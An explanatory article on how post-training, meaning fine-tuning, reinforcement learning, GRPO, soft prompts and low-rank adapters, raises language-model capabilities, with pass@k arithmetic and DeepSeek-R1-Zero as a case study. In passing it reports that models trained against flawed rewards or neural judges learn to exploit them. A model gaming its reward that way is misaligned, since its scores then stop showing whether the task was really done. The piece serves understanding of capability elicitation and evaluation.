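# How fine-tuning and soft training raise an AI model's capabilities after it is built

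## What can still change after a model has been built?

A large language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its output depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that set how strongly the parts of its network act on one another. Developers set these numbers through training rather than by hand. Training happens in several stages, and after the largest one the model still needs more work before it becomes the product people use.

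That largest stage is pre-training. The developer feeds the model an enormous collection of text, and at every position the model assigns a probability to each token that could come next. A training algorithm compares these probabilities with the actual next token and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. The task is simple, but the text is full of arithmetic, legal argument and working code, and a model predicts such text better if its weights capture some of the structure behind it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, pre-training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers call the resulting model a base model.

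### What a base model holds and fails to use

A base model continues text, and a continuation need not be an answer. The standard example is GPT-3, which OpenAI offered to paying customers from 2020. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) explains that GPT-3 was trained to predict the next word of internet text rather than to carry out a user's task. In an example OpenAI published, GPT-3 was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences, and it responded with further requests to explain gravity, relativity and the big bang to a six-year-old. Fortune (2022) used the same example to show how hard it could be to get the text one wanted. The response is a plausible continuation, since the original request could easily appear in a list of exercises on a web page. It is almost no evidence of whether GPT-3's weights held the facts about the moon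 landing.

A skill can also stay hidden through chance. The model outputs probabilities and the surrounding software draws tokens from them, so the same prompt gives different text on different runs. On a hard problem one run may start down a method that works and the next down one that doesn't. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, measured how much this matters. They took GPT models, continued the training on public Python code to make a model named Codex, and set it 164 hand-written programming problems, with automatic tests to check each program. With one attempt per problem Codex solved 28.8%. With 100 attempts per problem it produced at least one working program for 70.2%. The weights were identical in both cases, so for roughly four problems in ten a correct program was within reach and yet was not what a single run delivered. (Codex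 is not strictly a base model, but its extra training was more next-token prediction on raw code, which makes it a fair stand-in.)

Elicitation means getting a model to show an ability it already has, through better prompts, tools or more training. OpenAI said its 2022 tuning of GPT-3 "unlocks" abilities that were already there, because the tuning used less than 2% of the computing power and data of pre-training and so had little room to teach anything new. That argument is suggestive but not conclusive, since a small amount of training could still teach a small thing. *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, an essay in the AI research newsletter Interconnects, compares the base model to a Formula 1 chassis, which a team keeps all season while it finds large gains in aerodynamics. The essay also acknowledges that later training can teach new skills, though it is hard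 to tell when a skill is really new. Training that lets a model do what it could not practically do before, even with many attempts, is called capability creation.

### The stages that follow

Post-training covers all the training that a developer applies to a base model afterwards. It usually has three ingredients.

In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects prompts with good responses and trains the model further on them. This teaches the model to answer a prompt instead of just continuing its text.

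In preference training, a person or another model judges which of two answers is better, and the training makes answers like the preferred one more likely. Reinforcement learning from human feedback does this through a separate model that predicts the human rankings, while direct preference optimization (DPO) trains directly on the pairs.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on its own attempts at a task, such as a mathematics problem, so it needs no example answers for the model to copy. An automatic check finds which attempts are correct, and the training rewards those.

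Models don't always go through these stages in the order listed. *Represented but misread* (2026), a comparison of open models before and after post-training, records that OLMo 2 went through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then RLVR. Apertus 1.5, another open model, went through reinforcement learning before DPO and finished with an alignment stage. In one line of OLMo 3, reinforcement learning is applied directly to the base model, without supervised fine-tuning.

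Olmo 3 is the best case for comparing the time spent on each stage, because the Allen Institute for AI published every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports about 47 days for building the larger base model, on up to 1,024 chips and some 5.5 trillion tokens of initial text, and about 9 days for post-training. Post-training took less computing than the 9 days suggest, because the team repeated stages to find good settings, often on a fraction of the chips, and lost days to unstable hardware. After the release, the team continued its best reinforcement learning run for another 21 days on 224 chips and published the improved model as Olmo 3.1 Think, with no new pre-training.

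The line between base model and post-training is less clear than the terms suggest. Between pre-training and post-training, the OLMo team added a stage they call midtraining, which used 100 billion tokens of selected material. They deliberately included instructions with answers and worked reasoning to prepare the model for post-training. The result is still called a base model, so a claim that a base model "already had" some ability is hard to interpret without knowing what the developer had trained it on by then.

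### Changes to the weights and changes around them

All of these stages alter the weights, but a good deal of improvement comes from changing what surrounds the weights instead. The simplest change is a better prompt, with a clearer instruction or a few solved examples before the question. Developers and users can also let the model produce more intermediate reasoning before it answers, which uses more computing power at the time of use. They can add tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code, and scaffolding, the software that connects the tools to the model, stores notes and lets the model work through a task in steps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes the model from the system for this reason: GPT-5 is a model, whereas ChatGPT is a system that joins several models to a chat interface, content filters and web access.

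"Post-training enhancement" is the broad term for any technique, of either kind, that improves a model after pre-training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing at the time of use, whereas earlier gains came mostly from bigger models and more pre-training. The two kinds of change also reinforce each other. For example, training a model to use tools well can make the same scaffolding more effective.

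Anyone with access to a model can rewrite a prompt or build scaffolding. But to change the weights, a person needs either a copy of them, which the makers of open-weight models publish for download, or a developer who offers fine-tuning as a service.

"Soft training" is not a standard term. Here it means light adjustments that involve training but leave all or nearly all of the original weights unchanged. Researchers call most of these methods parameter-efficient fine-tuning. One example is a soft prompt, a short run of learned numbers placed before the user's text. Another is an adapter, a small set of new weights that works alongside the frozen original ones. A prompt that a person types is not soft training, because no training is involved. Ordinary fine-tuning of the whole model is not soft training either, even when the dataset is tiny and the cost trivial. RLVR counts as soft training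 if it updates only an adapter, but not if it updates the full set of weights.

### Three meanings of "the model can do it"

Suppose a tester reports that a model can write a working exploit for a certain software flaw. This could mean that the model does so by default, when asked once in the ordinary way. It could also mean that the model succeeds in some of many attempts, or that it now fails no matter how many times it is asked but would succeed after modest further training.

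Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, describe behaviour that a model produces stably by default as lying in a "basin", and behaviour that is rare in a single attempt but turns up over many as lying in a "tail". They also explain that "possible" is too weak a word, because a language model gives nearly every string of tokens some probability above zero and so, strictly speaking, could write almost anything. The more useful test is what the model produces within a limited budget, which depends on the number of attempts, how the software draws tokens and how one checks the results.

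The usual measure for success over many attempts is pass@k. For a single problem, it is the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If every attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 2% chance of success per attempt, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.98^100, or about 13%. The chance of at least one success is therefore about 87%. The table adds three problems from the Codex tests, for which Chen and colleagues give single-attempt chances of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005.

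| Chance per attempt | At least one success in 10 | At least one success in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 17% | 84% | over 99.9% |
| 2% | 18% | 87% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% |

A model that solves a problem on 2% of attempts would seem incapable to someone who asks once, but fairly good to someone who can make a hundred attempts and check the answers. Training that raised the success rate from 2% to 87% would give one attempt the same chance of success that a hundred had before, without enabling the model to solve any problem it could never solve before.

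*Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) defines pass@k for a set of problems as the chance of solving a problem within k attempts, averaged over the set. Models with the same average at k = 1 can differ widely at larger k. For example, a model with a 2% chance on every problem would score 2% with one attempt and solve about 87% of the problems with 100 attempts at each. A model that always solves 2% of the problems and never solves the rest would score 2% in both cases. The two models' prospects under further training are quite different, which the single-attempt score doesn't show.

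In practice nobody knows p, so pass@k has to be estimated. Chen and colleagues make n attempts, more than k, count the c correct ones, and compute the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n would include at least one correct one. They show that putting the share of successful attempts into the formula instead gives a biased estimate. With 4 correct out of 200, for example, their method gives a pass@100 of 94%, while the formula gives 87%. Both calculations assume that the attempts are independent draws. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) objects to evaluations that break this assumption by counting the test cases of one submitted program as separate attempts.

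A high pass@k also needs careful interpretation, because it assumes that something can recognise the correct attempt. A version of Codex with extra fine-tuning produced a working program within 100 attempts for 77.5% of problems, but only 44.5% were solved when Chen and colleagues picked the attempt to which the model gave the highest average probability. Qu (2026) points out in *Primitives and Paths* that lucky guesses can also raise pass@k on tasks with few possible answers. On a question with four options, sixteen blind guesses include the right one 99% of the time. Repeated failure does not prove that a model cannot solve a problem. Qu notes that limited sampling cannot distinguish a probability of zero from a very small one, and the Codex problem with a 0.005 chance of success would remain unsolved after 100 attempts about 60% of the time.

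"It could after modest training" is the loosest of the three meanings because it depends on how much training counts as modest. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) gives a nearly formal definition, in which an ability in the pre-trained model is relevant to a task if fine-tuning on far less data than pre-training can turn it into correct output. Nordby (2025), in *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, uses soft prompts to measure how far a model is from a given behaviour. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier experiment with a model that was pre-trained only on error-free mathematics solutions and had not learned to correct mistakes. Fine-tuning all its weights did not supply the skill unless it ran for about as long as pre-training, and training of that length is no longer modest because it amounts to pre-training again.

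A forecaster who extrapolates from what models do by default will miss skills that models show only 2% of the time but that post-training alone would make routine. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) finds that the gap between base and post-trained models varies with the task, so no single correction fixes this. A tester who sees a model fail a dangerous task once may wrongly conclude that it cannot do the task. The model may still succeed for somebody who has a hundred attempts and a way to check the results, or who trains it a little further.

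## How do fine-tuning and reinforcement learning make a rare success common?

A model that solves a problem on 2% of its attempts can already write a correct solution, so post-training only has to make correct solutions more frequent. Modest improvements at each step can greatly raise the overall success rate. If a solution takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right 82% of the time, it will get all 20 right on about 2% of attempts. If training raises the figure for each step to 98%, the model will succeed on about 67% of attempts. Real solutions don't divide into equal, independent steps, so this arithmetic is only an illustration.

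### Learning from demonstrations

In supervised fine-tuning, each demonstration pairs a prompt x with a good response y. Let p_θ(y|x) be the probability that a model with weights θ assigns to the response y after the prompt x. Training looks for weights that make this loss small:

L(θ) = − average of log p_θ(y|x) over the demonstrations

A response is a string of tokens, so log p_θ(y|x) is the sum of each token's log probability given everything before it. A demonstrated token adds 3.9 to the loss if the model gave it a probability of 2%, 0.7 at 50%, and only 0.01 at 99%. Fine-tuning uses the same kind of loss as pre-training, but on different text.

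The network gives every token in its vocabulary a score and then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. For a demonstrated token with probability p, the loss pushes the token's score up in proportion to 1 − p and every other token's score down in proportion to that token's own probability. The correction is therefore large when the model gives the demonstrated token a low probability, and it shrinks as that probability rises. All the scores depend on the same weights, so an update also shifts probabilities for prompts that resemble the demonstrations, and sometimes for prompts that don't.

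The loss does not depend on who or what produced the demonstrations, which might come from human experts, a search program, or a stronger model. Li and Liu emphasize this because people often dismiss supervised fine-tuning as imitation without asking what the model imitates. Perfect training would reproduce the distribution of the demonstrations, including their mistakes, so if a tenth of the worked solutions contained a mistake, a tenth of the model's would too. If no demonstration contains the behaviour the developer wants, the loss does not push the model towards it.

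The demonstrations can come from the model itself. A developer can draw 200 attempts from the model that succeeds 2% of the time, keep the four or so that pass an automatic check, and fine-tune on those. This trains the model only on solutions it could already write, and makes it write them more often. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, compares two versions of this method on a model with 1.3 billion parameters (weights). One version drew all the attempts from the model as it stood before this training, and the other drew them from the model as it changed during training. The two did about equally well at first, but the second did clearly better later on, when the improved model's solutions differed more from its old ones.

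### Distillation from a stronger model

In distillation, a stronger model (the teacher) writes the demonstrations used to fine-tune a weaker one (the student). This is the clearest case in which supervised fine-tuning can add behaviour that the student, for practical purposes, lacked.

*DeepSeekMath* writes supervised fine-tuning and several kinds of reinforcement learning as one formula. In each method, an update takes the directions in weight space that would make particular responses more probable, multiplies each by a coefficient, and adds them up. In supervised fine-tuning the coefficient is always 1, so a solution that the model would write once in a million attempts counts in full once a teacher has written it. In reinforcement learning the responses come from the model itself, which would need about a million attempts to produce that solution once.

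The drawback of distillation is that it depends on a teacher model that already has the skill. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that full-scale distillation often needs a large collection of the teacher's solutions, that its outcome varies with their quality and mixture, and that it can make the student forget other things.

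### Rewards that pull on the base model's probabilities

Reinforcement learning replaces the demonstration with a score for the model's own response. In the standard version a penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. For each prompt x, training looks for the distribution q that maximises

E[R(x,y)] − β · KL(q ‖ p0)

Here p0(y|x) is the probability of response y under the starting model, and q(y|x) is its probability under the new one. R(x,y) is the reward for response y, and E[R(x,y)] is the average reward when responses come from q. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q has moved from p0:

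KL(q ‖ p0) = sum over all y of q(y|x) · log( q(y|x) / p0(y|x) )

The penalty is zero when q and p0 are equal, and it grows as q puts weight on responses that were rare under p0. The positive number β sets how strong the penalty is. Developers introduced it largely because a model trained to maximize a flawed reward without any such limit will learn to exploit the flaws.

The best q has a simple form. The probabilities q(y|x) must add up to 1, so one adds a Lagrange multiplier λ for that constraint and sets the derivative with respect to each q(y|x) to zero:

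R(x,y) − β · [ log( q(y|x) / p0(y|x) ) + 1 ] − λ = 0

Only R, q and p0 vary from one response to another. Solving for q and collecting the rest into a constant gives

q(y|x) = p0(y|x) · exp( R(x,y) / β ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of p0(y|x) · exp(R(x,y)/β) over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The KL term is convex, so this is the maximum and not some other stationary point. In words, the new model is the old one with each response's probability multiplied by a factor that rises exponentially with its reward.

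If the reward is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, and β is 0.2, a correct response gets the factor exp(1/0.2) = exp(5), about 148.4, and a wrong one gets exp(0) = 1. If the base model succeeds 2% of the time, correct responses have a total weight of 0.02 × 148.4 ≈ 2.97 and wrong ones 0.98. The new success rate is 2.97 / (2.97 + 0.98), or about 75%. If the base model succeeds once in a million attempts, the same factor raises its success rate to only about 0.015%.

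It may seem odd that the optimum stops at 75% when it could go to 100%. At 75% the penalty comes to 0.48, which leaves 0.27 of the reward. Moving all the way to 100% would earn the full reward of 1 but cost a penalty of 0.78, leaving 0.22. A smaller β makes the move cheaper:

| Success rate of the base model | β = 0.5 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | 60% | 97% | over 99.9% |
| 2% | 13% | 75% | 99.8% |
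| 0.5% | 3.6% | 43% | 99.1% |
| One in a million | 0.0007% | 0.015% | 2.2% |

With β at 0.2, any skill that starts with a success rate above about 0.7% ends up succeeding more than half the time. A skill that starts at 0.1% reaches only 13%. Li and Liu note that this kind of threshold can make a behaviour seem to appear suddenly, even though training has only reweighted what the model could already write.

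The formula also keeps the proportions among equally rewarded responses. If half of the base model's correct answers came from sound reasoning and half from lucky guesses, both kinds would become more common by the same factor, and half of the ideal new model's correct answers would still be lucky guesses.

All of this describes an ideal solution that training may not reach. It assumes that training can set the probabilities for each prompt separately and account for every possible response, however rare. In practice, training adjusts one set of weights shared across prompts, using a finite number of samples.

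In practice, the KL penalty is often weak or missing. *DeepSeekMath* used a β of 0.04, which would raise even the one-in-a-million success above 99.9% if the formula applied directly (it doesn't quite, because the method rescales the rewards). More recent recipes, including *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), *AgentMath* (2025) and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), drop the penalty altogether, the first two to encourage exploration. With no penalty, the ideal solution would put all its probability on correct responses, provided the base model gave them any at all. Very rare successes then stay rare mostly because training can reward a success only after the model produces one, a requirement the formula leaves out.

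### One step of GRPO

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, shows where that limit comes from. An older method, proximal policy optimization, trains a second network alongside the model to predict how much reward to expect at each point in a response. This network is typically about as large as the model, so training it takes a lot of extra memory and computing. GRPO avoids the need for this network by comparing several answers to the same question.

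Take a question that the model answers correctly 2% of the time. The training program draws 16 answers from the model and gives each a reward r, 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. It then computes an advantage for each answer:

advantage = (r − group average) / group standard deviation

If exactly one of the 16 answers is correct, the average is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is about 0.24, so the correct answer gets an advantage of about +3.9 and each wrong answer gets about −0.26. The program changes the weights to make the correct answer's tokens more probable and the wrong answers' tokens less probable, in proportion to these numbers. If eight answers had been correct, the advantages would have been +1 and −1, so a correct answer gets a much stronger push when it is the only one.

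In this basic form, every token of an answer gets the same advantage, so if an answer contains a wrong step but still reaches the correct result, the update reinforces that step too. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a version that scores each step separately, but it requires a model that can judge unfinished reasoning.

GRPO also stops rewarding an update once it has changed a token's probability by more than a set proportion. With a limit of 20%, for example, a token at 50% can rise to 60% before the limit applies, but a token at 1% can rise only to 1.2%. This makes it harder to reinforce the rare choices that a hard problem may require. *AgentMath* therefore uses a variant with a looser upper limit, to help the model learn from initially improbable tokens.

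After the update, the program draws new answers from the changed model and repeats the process, usually thousands of times. At a success rate of 2%, a group of 16 answers contains at least one correct answer about 28% of the time (1 − 0.98^16). In the other 72% of groups, every reward is 0, so the average reward and every advantage are also 0. Such a group gives no signal about which answers to prefer, as Cai and colleagues show, so the computing used to produce it teaches the model nothing about the task.

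Learning can still speed up as the model improves. Once the success rate reaches 10%, about 81% of groups of 16 answers contain a correct one, so the model learns from most of its attempts. Practice on easier questions can also help with harder ones, because the model uses the same weights for both. But at a success rate of one in a million, only about one group in 62,500 would contain a correct answer to reinforce. A group in which all 16 answers are correct also gives no signal, so training on questions the model has mastered wastes computing.

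### Curricula and hints

The simplest remedy is to choose questions that the model sometimes answers correctly and sometimes doesn't. *Reasoning Curriculum* trains only on groups of answers that include at least one correct and one incorrect. A developer can also draw more answers per question. *DeepSeekMath* drew 64. At a 2% success rate, drawing 64 answers instead of 16 raises the share of useful groups from 28% to 73%, but takes four times as much computation per question. A curriculum changes the questions as the model improves, introducing harder problems once the model has some chance of solving them.

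Hints make a hard question easier by supplying part of the answer. In the 20-step example above, a model that receives the first ten steps has to get only ten more right, which it does on about 14% of attempts. A group of 16 attempts then contains at least one success about 91% of the time. Training can shorten the hint as the model gets better at the remaining steps. Cai and colleagues describe earlier work on reverse curriculum learning, which applies this principle by starting the model from a late point in a worked solution.

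Their own method combines a curriculum with a very small amount of distillation. They drew 256 answers per problem to find how many attempts a model needed before its first success. They picked 20 problems, ten that took the model a little over 32 attempts and ten that would take just over 256. A teacher model wrote structured solutions to these, and the researchers fine-tuned the student on them before running ordinary GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty. They repeated this cycle three times.

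Across five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the average share of mathematics problems solved within 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points over the starting models. Ordinary reinforcement learning alone lowered that share by 0.5 points. The comparison is good evidence that the combination works, but it does not show how much of the gain came from the teacher's solutions and how much from the ordering of the problems.

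### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

In January 2025 DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which remains the best-known demonstration of how much rewards alone can improve a base model. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the team started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters, and applied GRPO without any supervised fine-tuning first. The prompt asked for reasoning followed by an answer but gave no advice on how to reason. A program rewarded the model when its final answer to a mathematics problem matched the reference or its code passed the tests, and gave a further reward for putting the reasoning between the right tags. The team did not use a neural network to judge the reasoning, because they had found that models learn to exploit such judges during long training.

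At each step, the model generated 16 answers to each of 32 questions, or about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 steps. Its average score with one attempt per problem on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer among 16 attempts raised the score to 86.7%. DeepSeek-V3, which the company made from the same base model with conventional post-training, scored 39.2% with one attempt. That comparison matters more than the starting score because a base model may do poorly on a test even when it has the skill to solve the problems.

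Some of the gain came from longer responses. During training, the model wrote more before answering, and it increasingly checked its work and tried alternatives. Both its score and its response length jumped when the team doubled the maximum length after step 8,200. The finished model thus used more computing per attempt than the base model, so their scores do not compare the two at equal computing.

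The base model could already produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to find and strengthen. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of mathematics and code in its pre-training data. They also noticed that some web pages in the data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so some distillation may have happened by accident before post-training began. Researchers still dispute how much of a gain like this is a new ability.

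DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so the team built a second model, DeepSeek-R1, from the same base. They collected thousands of R1-Zero's solutions with correct answers, had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite them to be more readable, and fine-tuned the base model on the results. This early version scored 59.0% on AIME. Fine-tuning on a few thousand demonstrations had produced about 70% of the gain that R1-Zero made over millions of attempts, although the demonstrations came from those attempts. Further rounds of reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning, one of them on about 800,000 examples, raised the final model's score to 79.8%.

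### Abilities that post-training weakens

R1-Zero also got worse at following explicit instructions, such as those about length or format. On IFEval, which tests this skill, the base model scored 58.6% and R1-Zero scored 46.6%. DeepSeek-R1, whose training also covered general requests, scored 83.3%.

Training on mathematics can weaken a model's other abilities, which researchers call forgetting. The updates change shared weights, and GRPO computes its KL penalty only on answers to the training questions, so nothing in the procedure protects skills that those questions never exercise. The ideal formula does not include this effect. For a prompt on which every response earns the same reward, the factors cancel and q equals p0, so under the formula, training on mathematics should leave everything else unchanged.

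In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) measured forgetting in seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 4 to 80 billion parameters. They trained each on legal or medical material and compared it with the original on 28 existing benchmarks. Under matched training conditions, supervised fine-tuning lowered scores by an average of 12.66% relative to the original model, while preference training with DPO lowered them by 2.71%. This may be partly because DPO, like the objective above, keeps the model near its starting point, while the plain supervised loss has no term that does so. In a smaller test on legal data, GRPO lowered scores by about as much as DPO on average, but some models lost more of their ability to follow instructions and formats, much as R1-Zero had.

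The losses varied widely. Supervised fine-tuning on legal data cut the Llama models' scores on multilingual tests by up to 29.4%. Larger models didn't consistently lose less. After legal training, an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model gained slightly on a standard knowledge test and on IFEval, but its multilingual scores fell by 16.4%. A developer who checked only the two standard tests would have missed this drop.

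Some of the largest drops are not clearly losses of ability. After supervised fine-tuning, the Gemma models' willingness to attempt underspecified tasks fell by 54.9% because they refused more often, but refusing may be the better response when a request lacks necessary information. Thede and colleagues acknowledge that some changes are trade-offs that depend on the application. Other drops were easy to reverse. The Llama models' instruction-following scores fell by 13.5% after supervised fine-tuning, but DPO then brought them back to within 1.7% of the original. This suggests that supervised fine-tuning made the skill less likely to appear without erasing it, though DPO could also have retaught part of it.

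All seven models had already gone through their makers' post-training, so the figures show the effect of further training on a finished model, which is what a company adapting a model usually starts with. They don't show what a base model loses in its first round of post-training.

Thede and colleagues also tried to prevent forgetting. Replacing the legal data with general instruction data helped some abilities and hurt others. Blending the trained weights with the original ones reduced forgetting, but keeping more of the original weights also lost more of the improvement on legal tasks. Training small adapters instead of the full weights led to the same trade-off.

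## How little training is enough?

Small adapters show that training can alter a model's behaviour by changing only a small part of the model. The amount of training can be measured by how many weights (the numbers that training adjusts) it changes, how many examples it uses or how much computing power it takes, and reducing one does not necessarily reduce the others. A developer can adjust a thousandth of the usual number of weights and still need millions of examples, or update every weight using only a thousand examples.

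### Soft prompts

A language model converts each token of its input into a vector, a list of d numbers, before the first layer processes it. For a typed prompt, these vectors come from a fixed table with one entry per token in the vocabulary. A soft prompt is a set of L extra vectors that don't come from the table. The developer places them before the input, runs the frozen model and computes the usual loss on the desired output. The training algorithm then works backward through the model to calculate how each number in the extra vectors affected the loss, and adjusts only those numbers. With L = 20 and d = 4,096, it trains 20 × 4,096 = 81,920 numbers, however many parameters the model has.

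Two results from 2021, on models since superseded, showed what soft training can do. Qin and Eisner (2021), in *Learning How to Ask*, used it to find out which facts a model had stored. In their example, the prompt for a person's year of death is the person's name followed by "performed until his death in". The wording suits a male singer but not the painter Mary Cassatt. Training can weaken "performed" and "his" without deleting them, which is impossible in a typed prompt.

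On a standard collection of facts, BERT, an early model that fills in blanks, ranked the right answer first 31.1% of the time with hand-written prompts and 50.7% with a trained mixture of soft prompts. Soft prompts trained from random vectors reached 48.1%, so starting from sensible English made little difference. BERT had evidently stored facts that the hand-written prompts missed, though these may not account for the whole 20-point gain. Some datasets had as few as six distinct answers, and training could have tuned the prompts toward the common ones. Qin and Eisner still found some benefit when no answer in the test had appeared in training.

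*The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021) compared soft prompts with full fine-tuning of Google's T5 models on eight language-understanding tasks. Soft prompts did clearly worse on the small models but caught up at 11 billion parameters, with over 20,000 times fewer trained numbers per task. Most of the models needed a prompt of more than one vector to do well, but the largest needed only one. Lester and colleagues suggest that a larger model needs less signal to produce a given behaviour. This describes the pattern more than it explains it, but it fits the idea that a larger model has more skills for a prompt to select from.

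T5 was pre-trained to fill gaps in text, so for their default models the researchers first trained all the weights to continue text, for a tenth as many steps as the original pre-training. Without this extra training, several mid-sized models never learned to output a valid label on many tasks and scored 0%. That score mostly reflects the form of the output, so it is weak evidence of whether the models could have worked out the answers.

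### Prompt length as a measure of distance

Nordby uses the length of a soft prompt to measure how far a model is from a behaviour. If one trained vector produces the behaviour, the model was already close to it. If it takes hundreds, the behaviour is remote. For a model M, task data D and a loss threshold T, the conditional distance is

C(M, D, T) = the smallest n for which loss(M, D, n) ≤ T

where loss(M, D, n) is the loss after training a soft prompt of n vectors. The tasks he tested have no obvious threshold, so Nordby mostly looks for saturation, the length at which a further vector no longer lowers the loss by a meaningful amount. He prefers soft prompts to adapters for this purpose because an adapter changes the model's internal workings and might add an ability, whereas a soft prompt acts only through the input.

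Nordby tested this on Pythia models with 70 to 410 million parameters, which are tiny by current standards. The table gives losses for the 160-million-parameter model. These losses are comparable only within a column.

| Vectors in the soft prompt | Ordinary text | Repeating one token | Repeating nine tokens | Pathfinding | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.99 | 23.5 | 16.3 | 3.80 | 2.40 |
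| 1 | 3.00 | 0.18 | 4.04 | 1.08 | 1.66 |
| 4 | 3.00 | under 0.01 | 1.92 | 0.67 | 1.41 |
| 16 | 3.00 | 0 | 0.37 | 0.59 | 1.20 |
| 64 | 3.00 | 0 | under 0.01 | 0.61 | 1.01 |
| 1,024 | – | – | – | – | 0.91 |

Predicting ordinary text serves as a check. As expected, a soft prompt did not help, because pre-training had already optimised the model for this task. The model needs almost no prompting to repeat a token over and over. In the pathfinding task, the model reads a small grid and writes the compass moves that lead from one square to another. Most of the improvement on this task comes from the first four vectors of the soft prompt.

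For chess, by contrast, the loss was still falling after hundreds of vectors. A loss of 0.91 means the model gives the correct next token a probability of about 40% (a geometric average), compared with 9% without the prompt. Yet even the best model struggled to write legal moves. Nordby suspects it had no real chess ability, only mechanisms that training could repurpose for surface features such as the notation. A falling loss can therefore make a model seem closer to having a skill than it is.

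The length of a prompt is also a poor measure of how much training it took to find. In the pathfinding and chess tests, a separate small network produces each vector in the prompt from conditions such as the players' ratings. For a model of this width, each network has about 99,000 weights, so the longest chess prompt required training roughly 100 million weights. Nordby trained on about 28 million tokens of chess games.

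Nordby notes that results depend on settings such as the learning rate, that long prompts work only if the model can attend to all of them, and that most of the runs, on a single graphics card, stopped before training had finished. This may be why 64 vectors did slightly worse than 16 at pathfinding. Failing to elicit a behaviour therefore does not prove that the model lacks the ability. Nordby allows that even in chess, the models might have had some skill that the method missed because of the chosen notation.

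### Low-rank adapters

A low-rank adapter (LoRA, for low-rank adaptation) adds a learned change to a weight matrix W0 that itself stays frozen:

W = W0 + BA

If W0 has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, full fine-tuning adjusts all of its 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, B is a 4,096 × 8 matrix and A is an 8 × 4,096 matrix, so training adjusts 2 × 8 × 4,096 = 65,536 numbers, or about 0.4% as many. A reduces the layer's input vector to eight numbers, and B expands these into a correction to the layer's output. The adapter can therefore change the output along at most eight independent directions. Developers usually set B to zero at the start so that the adapter has no effect until training begins. After training, they can add BA to W0, so the model runs as fast as before.

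A model contains many such matrices. *How Low Can You Go* (2026) counts about 2.5 million trained numbers at rank 1 and 81 million at rank 32 for Qwen2.5-7B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Training fewer numbers mainly saves memory, because training stores extra information for every number it adjusts. Full fine-tuning of a model this size can take over 100 gigabytes of memory, according to *Geometry-Preserving Orthonormal Initialization for Low-Rank Adaptation in RLVR* (2026).

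### When adapters match full fine-tuning

The most influential recent evidence is *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) by Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company that offers adapter training as a service. The lab found that adapters match full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning, even at small ranks. Adapters placed only on the attention layers, which move information between tokens, did worse even with the same number of trained parameters. Adapters reduce computation much less than they reduce memory use. In a guide to reproducing these results, also titled *LoRA Without Regret*, Hugging Face estimates that they need about 67% of the compute of full fine-tuning, since every example still has to pass through the whole model.

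The company had expected the reinforcement learning result because rewards carry little information. A reward of 1 or 0 carries at most one bit, however long the answer. The 5.3 million answers that DeepSeek-R1-Zero produced in training yielded at most 5.3 million bits about correctness, or less than 700 kilobytes. A rank-1 adapter on a 7-billion-parameter model can store several times that much. A written demonstration, by contrast, can carry information in every token. In *RL Learning with LoRA*, the practitioner kalomaze warns that adapters can fall short on supervised data that contains a lot of new material.

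In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train just 13 numbers in an adapter for a Qwen2.5 model with about 8 billion parameters. The model then scored 91% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The adapter breaks each frozen weight matrix into its main directions and mixes these using fixed random matrices, and training only sets how much of each random mixture to add. On harder tests, they obtained 90% of the improvement with 1,000 times fewer trained numbers. Supervised fine-tuning needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger for the same performance, perhaps because it also trains the model to reproduce the demonstrations' wording.

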